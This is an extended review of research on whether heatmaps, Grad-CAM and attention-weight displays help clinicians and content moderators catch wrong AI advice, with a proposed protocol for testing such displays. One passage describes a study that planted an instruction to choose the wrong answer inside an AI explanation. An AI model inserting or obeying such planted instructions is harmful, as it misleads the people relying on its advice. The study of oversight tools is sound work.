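Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice from systematically biased AI models. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants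 to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

With an ordinary model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 points from the clinicians' baseline. With the biased predictions it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop, according to PSL Hub's 2023 summary of the trial. This is strong evidence against treating such explanations as a safeguard, because the trial was large, assigned explanations at random and tested the kind of failure that a heatmap is supposed to reveal. The 4.4-point gain is weaker evidence about explanations, because it includes the effect of the prediction itself.

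Poor software may not be the main reason heatmaps fail to reduce overreliance on AI. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. The researchers designed the explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model, yet neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

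One reason may be that clinicians don't examine an explanation more closely when they need to. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eyes while an AI gave them safe and unsafe advice. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more visual attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. A heatmap can't alert clinicians to unsafe advice if nothing prompts them to check it. The neurosurgeons who asked for explanations had a prompt, because they had already written down an answer and could see that the AI disagreed.

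Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, looked more closely at when explanations help. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was.

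Averaged over all the X-rays, the four conditions produced no significant difference in accuracy. But heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality conflicted with the quality of the advice. This could happen in two ways:

- The AI was right, but the heatmap marked the wrong area, and participants doubted good advice.
- The AI was wrong, but the heatmap marked a sensible area, and participants accepted bad advice.

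Better heatmaps would not solve the second case. A model can use the right part of the lung and still mistake one disease for another. A perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight that area, and a clinician could reasonably take it as support for the wrong diagnosis.

When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heatmaps. The skin experiment found the same difference among lay people. Heatmaps may cause less overreliance than text simply because people find them less persuasive.

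However, clear visual explanations can be persuasive. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw boxes around the important regions, which expert radiologists had prepared to imitate a good AI system. The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that was not significant. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong.

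All the advice in that experiment came with an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation. It also had no unaided baseline, and the cases with wrong advice may have been hard. Still, most participants were radiologists, and an accuracy of about one in four gives little reason to assume that expertise protects people from wrong advice that is stated confidently.

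### Studies in which heatmaps helped

Some studies report large benefits from heatmaps. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, asked three radiologists to read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%. The heatmaps overlapped well with tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn, and failed to highlight a lesion properly in only three to five images.

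Radiologists can perform extremely well with accurate heatmaps, but the study's design can't show that the heatmaps were the cause. The radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time because they had seen the images before. The study also had no condition in which radiologists saw only the model's prediction, and a heatmap that highlights a nodule more or less reveals that the model has found cancer. The model was right on over 99% of its test images, so radiologists could have reached nearly the same accuracy by following its predictions.

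The 912 test images were also not independent. They came from only 24 patients, about 38 images each, so one unusual patient could affect many readings. The model made only seven errors on those images, which left almost no opportunity to detect overreliance.

The time saving may not be typical. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, which randomised the order of the conditions, people took 39.6 seconds per image with a heatmap and 36.0 seconds with no explanation. A heatmap can shorten the search for a small nodule in a CT image, but it also takes time to look at. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task.

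Other favourable results come from physicians reading images outside their specialty. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 physicians with different levels of expertise read eight chest X-rays. According to Kayser and colleagues, visual explanations improved diagnosis among those who were not experts at the task. The original paper's title limits the benefit to correct advice, so the result could simply reflect people following the AI more.

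Ud Din and colleagues also list a study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues that used Grad-CAM on ultrasound videos of narrowed neck arteries. The study, run at three medical centres under real or near-real clinical conditions, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. In another study, done in clinical practice, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. According to the review, they did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. The heatmaps might explain the difference between the two results, but so might the disease, the specialty or how much the physicians already knew from other tests.

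The appearance of a heatmap can also affect accuracy. In a study with 16 clinicians, Famiglini and colleagues found that class activation maps, which include Grad-CAM, led to higher accuracy when they used finer features and conventional colours. Averaging results across all heatmaps may therefore hide differences between designs, although this study is too small to establish which designs work better.

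### What clinicians say about heatmaps

For each outcome, Ud Din and colleagues counted how many of the studies that explicitly measured it had results in each direction. The counts cover every kind of explanation, though most of the studies used heatmaps or similar methods.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
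| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI errs | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second row makes explanations look more useful than they are. It counts the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of that increase came from the prediction. The review acknowledges this elsewhere, but the counts don't show it. Neither of the positive safety results in the last row came from a heatmap. One came from showing doctors similar cases, and the other from presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

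The studies are also small, with about two thirds of the 51 involving ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The review's best evidence for an alternative to heatmaps is an experiment that favoured altered images showing what would have changed the AI's answer, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

Clinicians' own accounts of how heatmaps affect them are unreliable. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's explanations. Clinicians may sincerely report that a heatmap helped them when it had no effect on their answers.

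Heatmaps don't always raise stated trust. The neurosurgeons rated their trust in the AI at an average of 5.3 out of 10 before they knew anything about it, and 6.7 after seeing its accuracy figures from testing. After 25 scans with predictions and heatmaps, the average was 6.6, but individual ratings varied more. Using the system seems to have raised some neurosurgeons' trust and lowered others'.

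Gulum and colleagues found that ten radiologists reported low trust in heatmaps for prostate MRI, mainly because the maps did not locate lesions accurately. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The added detail had no significant effect on trust, but it made the system harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version.

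A radiologist should trust a model less if a heatmap reveals that it is using the wrong tissue, but not if the heatmap is an inaccurate picture of a good model. We can't tell from the prostate study whether lower trust was justified, because the radiologists had no way of knowing whether the fault was in the model or the map.

In the chest X-ray study, participants thought they were using four different AI models, although all four were equally accurate. They estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. They may have overrated the model with written explanations or underrated the one with heatmaps. Either way, the form of the explanation changed how accurate they thought the AI was.

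### Misplaced trust, little effect or a matter of expertise

The evidence suggests that heatmaps add little to the effect of the prediction. The most informative studies compare people who saw only a prediction with people who saw the same prediction and a heatmap. In these studies, the heatmap changed average accuracy by less than one point among lay people and neurosurgeons, and made no significant difference among doctors and students reading chest X-rays. Such studies could easily miss a small benefit or harm, but they give no reason to expect an improvement large enough to justify relying on a heatmap as a safety measure.

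People follow wrong AI advice almost as often without a heatmap as with one, so heatmaps account for only a small part of misplaced trust. They do the clearest harm when they mark a sensible region for a wrong diagnosis. Averages partly hide this harm because in other cases an obviously bad heatmap helps someone reject bad advice. An individual clinician usually can't tell which kind of case is on the screen.

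Expertise probably matters, but these studies don't show how much. Primary care physicians may have appeared resistant because their starting accuracy was very low, and radiologists did badly with wrong advice in the experiment that used boxes. A better comparison would give experts and non-experts cases that each group can usually diagnose alone, with enough wrong advice to measure how often they abandon a correct answer. Most experiments give each participant only two or three cases with wrong advice.

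The effects of attention maps are even less certain, because the review includes only two studies of them, too few to show whether clinicians react to them as they do to Grad-CAM. An attention map can highlight the same tissue whichever diagnosis the model gives, so the dangerous combination of a sensible-looking region and a wrong diagnosis may be at least as common as with Grad-CAM.

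## How people read highlighted words, in medicine and moderation

Trials of image heatmaps rarely use attention weights, but one study of medical text showed them to doctors. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues asked five medical experts from different specialties to sort research articles by study type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The experts worked on Epistemonikos, a platform for evidence-based medicine, and each labelled 200 articles.

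For each article, the experts saw the abstract, the category that XLNet, a transformer, predicted, and the probability it gave that category. Carvallo and colleagues averaged the attention weights from XLNet's final layer over the heads and showed them as background shading, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. A fourth condition had no highlighting. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the probability had been, from 1 to 5.

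They did not find the highlighted words very helpful. Average ratings for bars ranged from 1.57 to 1.75 across article types, while the averages reported for shading and text brightness ranged from 2.03 to 2.58. The average rating for the probability was above 4 for every type of article, whichever display accompanied it.

The preference for shading goes against common visualisation advice, which is to use bars because people judge length more accurately than colour. The experts also rated bars as more frustrating (49.4 on a workload questionnaire) than shading (30.3) or plain text (27.8).

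### What five experts can show

If attention highlighting obviously helped with this task, five experts would probably have noticed the benefit across 1,000 articles. The study is much weaker evidence about the display that doctors in general prefer. Its thousand ratings came from only five people, so they are not independent, and one or two people who disliked bars could account for much of the difference.

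The low ratings also don't show whether the problem was highlighting itself or the attention weights used for it. Abnar and Zuidema found that final-layer attention can agree poorly with how much removing each word changes a model's output, so the display may have marked unhelpful words. Highlighting the same abstracts at random, or with a more faithful method, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

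The ratings also don't show whether either kind of help improved the experts' decisions. XLNet had an average F1 score of 0.97 on its test articles. If it did as well in the study, each expert saw only about six wrong predictions across four displays. That is too few to measure overreliance, and it may explain why the experts found the probability so useful.

### Misreading accurate colours

Even if every weight faithfully measured influence, a reader would still have to judge importance from colour. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how well people do this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in random strengths of red. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. Because the shading was random, colour was the only real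 information about importance, so any other influence on the ratings was a distortion.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sentences from Wikipedia and analysed the answers of 64 people. The table gives F statistics, not points on the rating scale. A larger F statistic means clearer evidence of an effect.

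| Factor | Reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the word's colour | 728.9 | 580.9 |
| Word length | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Colour rank within the sentence | 4.4 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Word's position in the sentence | 0.0 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) |

People's ratings depended mostly on the colours. Word length had a much weaker effect, but it appeared in both experiments. In the reviews, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think ratings rose because longer words have a larger coloured area.

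Word length also affected ratings in two further studies by Schuff and colleagues, one with 25 German speakers and one that showed 60 people scores from integrated gradients instead of random scores. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study. Words in full capitals also received higher ratings in that study, by 1.91 on the statistical model's internal scale, although the estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.96).

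Readers' own opinions about which words matter also affected their ratings. In the review experiment, they rated words with strong positive or negative meanings higher than the colours justified. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. That judgement would be useful if the full stop were an attention sink that adds almost nothing, but it would mislead someone auditing a model that depends on punctuation.

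The colours of neighbouring words also changed how people read a word. In the random-colour experiment, Jacovi and colleagues found that a more strongly coloured neighbour made a word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as when "New" is shaded more strongly than "York", but less important if they were unrelated. These effects were small, with F statistics between 0.5 and 1.5. They also depended on which side the neighbour was on, and the pattern changed when 36 other people saw SHAP scores, so the effects would be hard to correct for in advance.

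None of these experiments used attention weights or tested clinicians, but attention displays use the same kind of colouring. In the note "no cough", the word "no" has only two letters, so a reader might underrate its importance even if both words had the same colour. Such distortions matter most when the colours are close, and would rarely make a pale word look more important than a dark one.

In the study with integrated gradients, bars eliminated the effect of word length, because every word had the same space for its bar, but not the effect of a word's rank within the sentence. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colours to offset the expected errors. This removed the drift in ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion related to word length.

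Carvallo's experts liked bars least, so a developer who chose a display by asking users might reject bars, even though people read them more accurately. The comparison is only suggestive, because Carvallo's study asked doctors what helped them, while the other study asked lay people what the display meant.

People may also barely look at an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice before giving their final answer. In a round with written and bar-chart explanations, the researchers slipped an instruction to choose the wrong answer into one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. Everyone had already given the same answer as the AI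 in that case, and people generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. But a person and an AI can agree on a wrong answer, and a quick glance at the explanation is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

### Whether highlighting makes moderators faster

Moderators have less time per decision than clinicians usually do, and they are still needed despite automation. *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on protecting moderators' well-being, reports that in 2024 X automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech.

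The best evidence on highlighting comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts from a public dataset. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with highlighted phrases labelled, for example, "target" or "dehumanizing comparison". The order of the three conditions varied between moderators.

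The policy rule made no difference to speed. The labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. Over 1,000 posts, that saves a moderator about 22 minutes. Nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change, and three became slower. All three had seen the highlights in their first batch, when they were still getting used to the posts.

Accuracy did not change significantly. Overall accuracy is a poor test of overreliance here, because 90% of the posts broke the rules and someone who flagged everything would have scored 90%. But each batch of 800 included 80 acceptable posts with misleading explanations and 80 hateful posts with wrong ones, and Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on either group. These results are fairly reassuring about experienced moderators, although they don't rule out a small increase in errors.

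We can learn little about attention displays from this result. People marked the highlighted phrases, because the best available model for producing such explanations had an F1 score of only 53%. The phrases also had labels explaining their role, which attention displays lack. Since the study had no condition with unlabelled highlights, we can't tell how much of the time saving came from the highlighting itself.

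Most of the moderators (84%) preferred the labelled highlights. Some complained that they still had to read the whole post for context, and the moderators stressed that highlights should guide their reading and not replace it.

### Other trials on hate speech and toxicity

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested attention weights with working moderators. The closest studies tested other kinds of explanation or used participants who were not working moderators.

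For *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 283 crowdworkers to stand in for moderators. Each judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. The classifier was wrong about half of them. Some crowdworkers saw words highlighted by LIME, some saw an edited version of the tweet that the classifier would not have flagged, and the rest saw no explanation.

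Highlighting made the work less distressing. Negative feelings, measured as the total of six five-point ratings, rose by 1.7 points over the session with highlights and by 3.4 points without any explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at the worst few words without reading the whole sentence. Reading this way may be less upsetting for the moderator, but it is a bad way to judge a post whose meaning depends on the rest of the sentence.

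The paper also reports that highlights led to significantly higher accuracy than edited tweets, but not significantly higher accuracy than no explanation. The first result is doubtful because the reported averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close to produce the reported effect size. Both are also below the 50% that a person would score by agreeing with the classifier every time.

More recent experiments have moved towards written hints. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people judged whether the last reply in each of 28 chatbot conversations was toxic. The experiment compared AI-generated hints with an AI label alone and with no help.

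Other researchers have tried to improve the attention weights. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one attention head in BERT to focus on words people had marked as the reason for a hateful or offensive label. On English posts, the score for overlap with those words was 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier method. But comprehensiveness in the deletion test was 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 for attention in an ordinary BERT model.

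The gap was wider on Portuguese posts, where comprehensiveness was 0.454 for the trained attention and 0.909 for LIME applied to an ordinary version of the same model. The training made the highlights much more like those a person would choose, but no better at showing which words influenced the model.

In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), five annotators assessed explanations from what appears to be a variant of this model. The 40 posts mixed correct and wrong labels with correct and wrong highlighting. This mix helps test whether good-looking highlights make a wrong label more convincing, but the annotators were evaluating explanations, not moderating posts.

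### A slur quoted in order to condemn it

People often have to repeat hateful words to object to them. Philosophers call this mentioning a word rather than using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models of the time often confused the two. GPT-4 wrongly classed 8.9% of replies that opposed hate speech as hateful, and the toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, did so for 20%.

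In an invented example, two classifiers read the post "He called my neighbour a [slur]. Nobody should say that." One uses the context and the other ignores it, but both give the slur an attention weight of 0.70, so their displays look much the same.

| | Ignores the context | Uses the context |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the slur | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hate score for the whole post | 0.90 | 0.15 |
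| Hate score without the slur | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hate score without "He called" and the second sentence | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The first classifier flags the post, and a moderator sees the slur in a strong colour. The highlight looks right because a person asked to mark the hateful part would choose the same word. It is also faithful, since removing the slur lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10. But the words that make the post acceptable are barely highlighted.

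Even a careful moderator can't tell from the pale words whether the classifier ignored them. The second classifier's display has the same pale words, but removing them raises its score from 0.15 to 0.88. This can happen because earlier layers have already added information from "called" and the second sentence to the slur's vector.

In a real example from Eilertsen and colleagues, a model correctly classed a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur as inoffensive, while placing about 99% of the displayed attention on the slur. They see this as a sign that the model focuses on relevant words. It also means a moderator could see the same highlight whether the model classed a post as offensive or inoffensive.

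Attention weights can't mark evidence against a violation, so raising the weight on "Nobody should say that" would not solve the problem. The labels in the Snapchat study could mark such evidence, because they included "negative stance". In one post from its dataset, the writer repeats an insult against women and answers "Shut up", which is labelled as negative stance. Calabrese and colleagues deleted such labels from some acceptable posts to imitate a model's mistakes. The moderators' accuracy on acceptable posts did not change significantly, so professionals may usually ignore a misleading highlight. However, the study gives no separate figure for quoted hate.

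Such posts may be uncommon. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quoted text and replaced slurs in replies that opposed hate speech, and the replies' average toxicity score barely changed. The paper concludes that mentions of hate speech were probably too rare to affect the average much. It may have missed some mentions, because people often leave out quotation marks in informal posts, as Gligorić and colleagues point out. Even a rare error can affect many people on a large platform, and this one affects people who are objecting to abuse.

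Written explanations could describe the context that a highlight leaves out, but they have a similar weakness. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed. The systems' agreement with annotators from those communities was close to chance. When the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' written reasons used its terms for both verdicts, but decisions improved in some models and worsened in others. A moderator reading those reasons would have found the right policy terms whether or not the model had understood the post. The systems date from around 2024, and current ones may do better.

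## How to test a display before an overseer relies on it

A hospital or platform that is considering an attention display can settle most of the dispute for its own product with five tests, in this order:

1. Find out what the display computes.
2. Remove the highlighted inputs, and compare the effect with removing random inputs and with a simple rival method.
3. Retrain the model from new random starting points and compare the maps.
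4. Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes.
5. Run a trial with the people who will use the display, including cases where the AI is wrong and a group that sees only the prediction.

The second, third and fourth tests measure faithfulness. Only the last test can show whether the display helps anyone. A buyer can run the second test if the product accepts altered inputs, but the third and fourth require the developer's cooperation.

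### What the display computes

The developer should state whether the display uses raw attention weights, rollout or gradient-weighted attention, which heads and layers it covers, how it handles attention sinks, and how it turns scores into colours. Users can't tell any of this from the screen.

An overseer can run two quick checks. The first is to request maps for two different diagnoses of the same image. If the maps are identical, the display can't explain why the model preferred one diagnosis to the other. The second is to run the same case twice and compare the maps. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists instability among the causes of harm from explanations, and gives the example of SHAP naming different important features when its random seed changes. Attention weights are normally the same on every run, so an attention display should pass this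 second check, but passing is not evidence of faithfulness.

### A deletion test on one patient

Suppose a model reads a clinical note and estimates the patient's risk of sepsis at 0.90. A tester removes five words from the note and measures how much the estimate falls, as *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) does for a model that detects dementia from text.

| Words removed | New risk | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
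| The five most attended | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Five random words | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Five chosen by one-at-a-time removal | 0.41 | 0.49 |

For the last row, the tester ranked the words by leave-one-out, as Jain and Wallace did, and then removed the top five together.

The display fails for this patient because the highlighted words had no more influence than random ones. The last row shows that five words in the note together account for more than half of the predicted risk, so a clinician who followed the highlighting would have checked the wrong words. Without that row, the developer could reply that the evidence was spread across the whole note and that no five words mattered much.

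One-at-a-time removal has an advantage in this comparison because it selects words with the same operation the test uses. A display should clearly beat random removal, but it doesn't need to match one-at-a-time removal.

One note is not enough to approve or reject the product. The result depends partly on which random words were drawn. In a 100-word note, about 23% of random five-word sets include at least one of the five most influential words, so the tester should average over many draws. The display may also work for some notes and not others. If removing the attended words had a larger effect than a random removal in 110 of 200 notes, a useless display would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, nearly one time in five. With 130 of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The tester should also report results separately for the notes that the model got wrong.

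Very confident models need a different measure. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes deepfake detectors whose scores are so close to 1.0 that removing parts of the image hardly changes them. An ordinary deletion curve ranked these detectors in the opposite order to every other measure. The replacement test divides each image into 64 squares, removes one at a time, and checks whether the squares with the highest Grad-CAM scores are also those that change the output most when removed. This works at any level of confidence because it uses only the rankings.

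For images, the simple alternative is to cover each region in turn. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compared this with a new, more elaborate masking method. The new method scored better over the whole curve, but covering regions did better for roughly the first 20% of pixels. An overseer looks mostly at the brightest areas, so we would give more weight to the start of the curve than to the overall score.

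### How deletion tests go wrong

A tester can't just delete part of an image, because something has to fill the gap. In their breast MRI study of September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues tried four ways of removing patches. They filled them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image, or left the pixels unchanged and stopped the transformer from attending to the patch. The figures are areas under the model's confidence curve, and lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

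| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beat random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat random removal by 0.176. A hospital that tested only with black patches might conclude that every map was useless.

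The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the test images. The model's confidence probably collapsed because the images looked so strange, whichever patches were missing. The order of the two best maps also changed with the fill, but this is a less serious problem than the loss of contrast with random removal, because the differences between the two maps were well within the margin of error.

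Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, which works only for transformers, because it removes the patch from the computation and leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. They compared the four methods only on gradient-based maps, so the study doesn't show how raw attention would have ranked with the other fills.

They also name two choices that can affect the result but that they did not vary. One is the size of the removed pieces. If the pieces are much smaller than a tumour, the model can still recognise it from what remains, and if they are much larger, the test can't separate the tumour from the tissue around it. The other is whether to track the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. For a display that appears beside a prediction, the model's own answer is the natural choice, because the display is supposed to explain that answer.

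The problem also occurs outside MRI. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. A buyer should ask for tests with at least two kinds of replacement and distrust a display that passes with only one.

### Whether the model can handle missing inputs

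Madsen and colleagues extend their warning about unfamiliar input, arguing that a removal test is valid only if the model learned during training what a missing input looks like. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in masked words, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. They have an interest in this standard because they built a model to meet it, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that model.

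Taken strictly, the standard would invalidate deletion tests on most existing medical products. We think this goes too far when the test includes random removal. In the sepsis example, removing five random words lowered the model's output by only 0.05, so missing words alone don't seem to disturb it much. Unfamiliarity is therefore less likely to have caused the fall of 0.49. Removing those particular words may still have left an unusually odd sentence, and replacing them with neutral words of the same kind would help to check this.

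The objection also applies to attention masking, since a model trained only on complete scans may perform badly on one with missing patches. Developers of new products can avoid this problem by masking random inputs during training. Madsen and colleagues say that masking during fine-tuning also works, though with weaker guarantees.

### Retraining and randomising the model

In the third test, the developer trains several copies of the model that differ only in their random starting points and compares their maps for the same patients. The developer can follow *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which compared maps from separately trained copies of one network, then from two different networks trained on the same chest X-rays. It also included networks trained directly to mark the abnormality, to show how much agreement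 was achievable.

Since different maps may reflect real differences between the models, the developer should also repeat the deletion test on each copy.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits the fourth test to Adebayo and colleagues. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random values, either all at once or layer by layer. Random weights contain no information about disease, so if the randomised model's map still looks like the original, the map mostly reflects the image or the drawing method. This test takes far less computation than retraining, so a developer could reasonably run it earlier.

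Some methods clearly fail the test of randomising a model's layers to see whether the maps change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image model, and the maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Attention-based maps can pass, as in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), where randomising the attention layers of a vision transformer destroyed the maps.

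The result of a randomisation test depends on how the tester measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map built into a vision transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, which looks like the map failed the test. Yet only 10.9% of the brightest tenth of patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. Comparing the brightest patches better reflects what an overseer sees.

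A model computes its attention weights before the final classifier runs, so randomising only the classifier could make the prediction meaningless while leaving a raw attention map unchanged. A tester who randomises the whole network at once would miss this weakness.

A saliency map must depend on the model's learned weights before an overseer can rely on it, but passing a test for this is not enough. The map can still highlight inputs that have little influence on the output.

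### The user trial

The trial should recruit the people who will use the product and randomly assign them to at least two groups, one that sees only the prediction and one that also sees the display. Without the first group, the trial cannot separate the effect of the display from the effect of the prediction. Explanations can improve accuracy in this comparison. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

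An average like this doesn't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice, so the trial should report results separately for right and wrong predictions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reported them separately for people reading X-rays with an AI's decision and heatmap. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students.

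Wrong predictions can do much more damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

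The number of wrong cases determines how large the trial must be. Suppose each group has 40 clinicians who see ten wrong predictions each, for 400 decisions per group, and about half of those decisions are correct. A difference between the groups of less than about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. The true margin would be wider, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Most products make too few errors to supply that many wrong cases naturally, so the trial has to include more of them than clinicians would see at work, which may make participants more suspicious than usual.

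A third group could see maps taken from other patients. If these help as much as the real maps, the benefit doesn't come from what the maps show. This check is worthwhile because people are poor at noticing bad maps. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) had people estimate ages with an AI's help and found that deliberately faulty saliency maps did not significantly reduce their trust in its predictions. They rated good maps 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71. Results from other kinds of explanation are less discouraging. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that unfaithful explanations lowered reported trust in a moderately accurate text classifier, while faithful ones did not lower it significantly.

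### What to show instead

If a display fails, the simplest substitute is the model's probability. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* called both the probability and the heatmap essential. A hospital can also check the probability against its own records. About 90% of the patients given a risk of 0.90 should turn out to have the disease. Few hospitals could check a heatmap as easily. But a probability that is accurate on average doesn't show which confident predictions are wrong, and it may make those mistakes more persuasive. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* suggests this is one reason wrong predictions misled clinicians identifying genetic syndromes.

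Showing similar past cases has some support. Ud Din and colleagues describe a small study of 16 clinicians in which accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and they suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think actively. However, similar images made lay people judging moles rely more on wrong advice, and busy users may ignore such images. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that a cancer tool's gallery of similar patients was a favourite of the people who helped build the tool, but wider audiences neither used the gallery nor saw its value.

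A third option is to show the measured effect of removal, such as "without these five words, the risk would be 0.41". This is a fact about the model, and it is what people usually think a heatmap shows. Measuring it takes many runs of the model, can miss evidence that appears twice, and has all the problems of replacement values. Even a faithful display may not be useful. Highlights from LIME, which estimates such effects, did not make the crowdworkers who judged tweets significantly more accurate.

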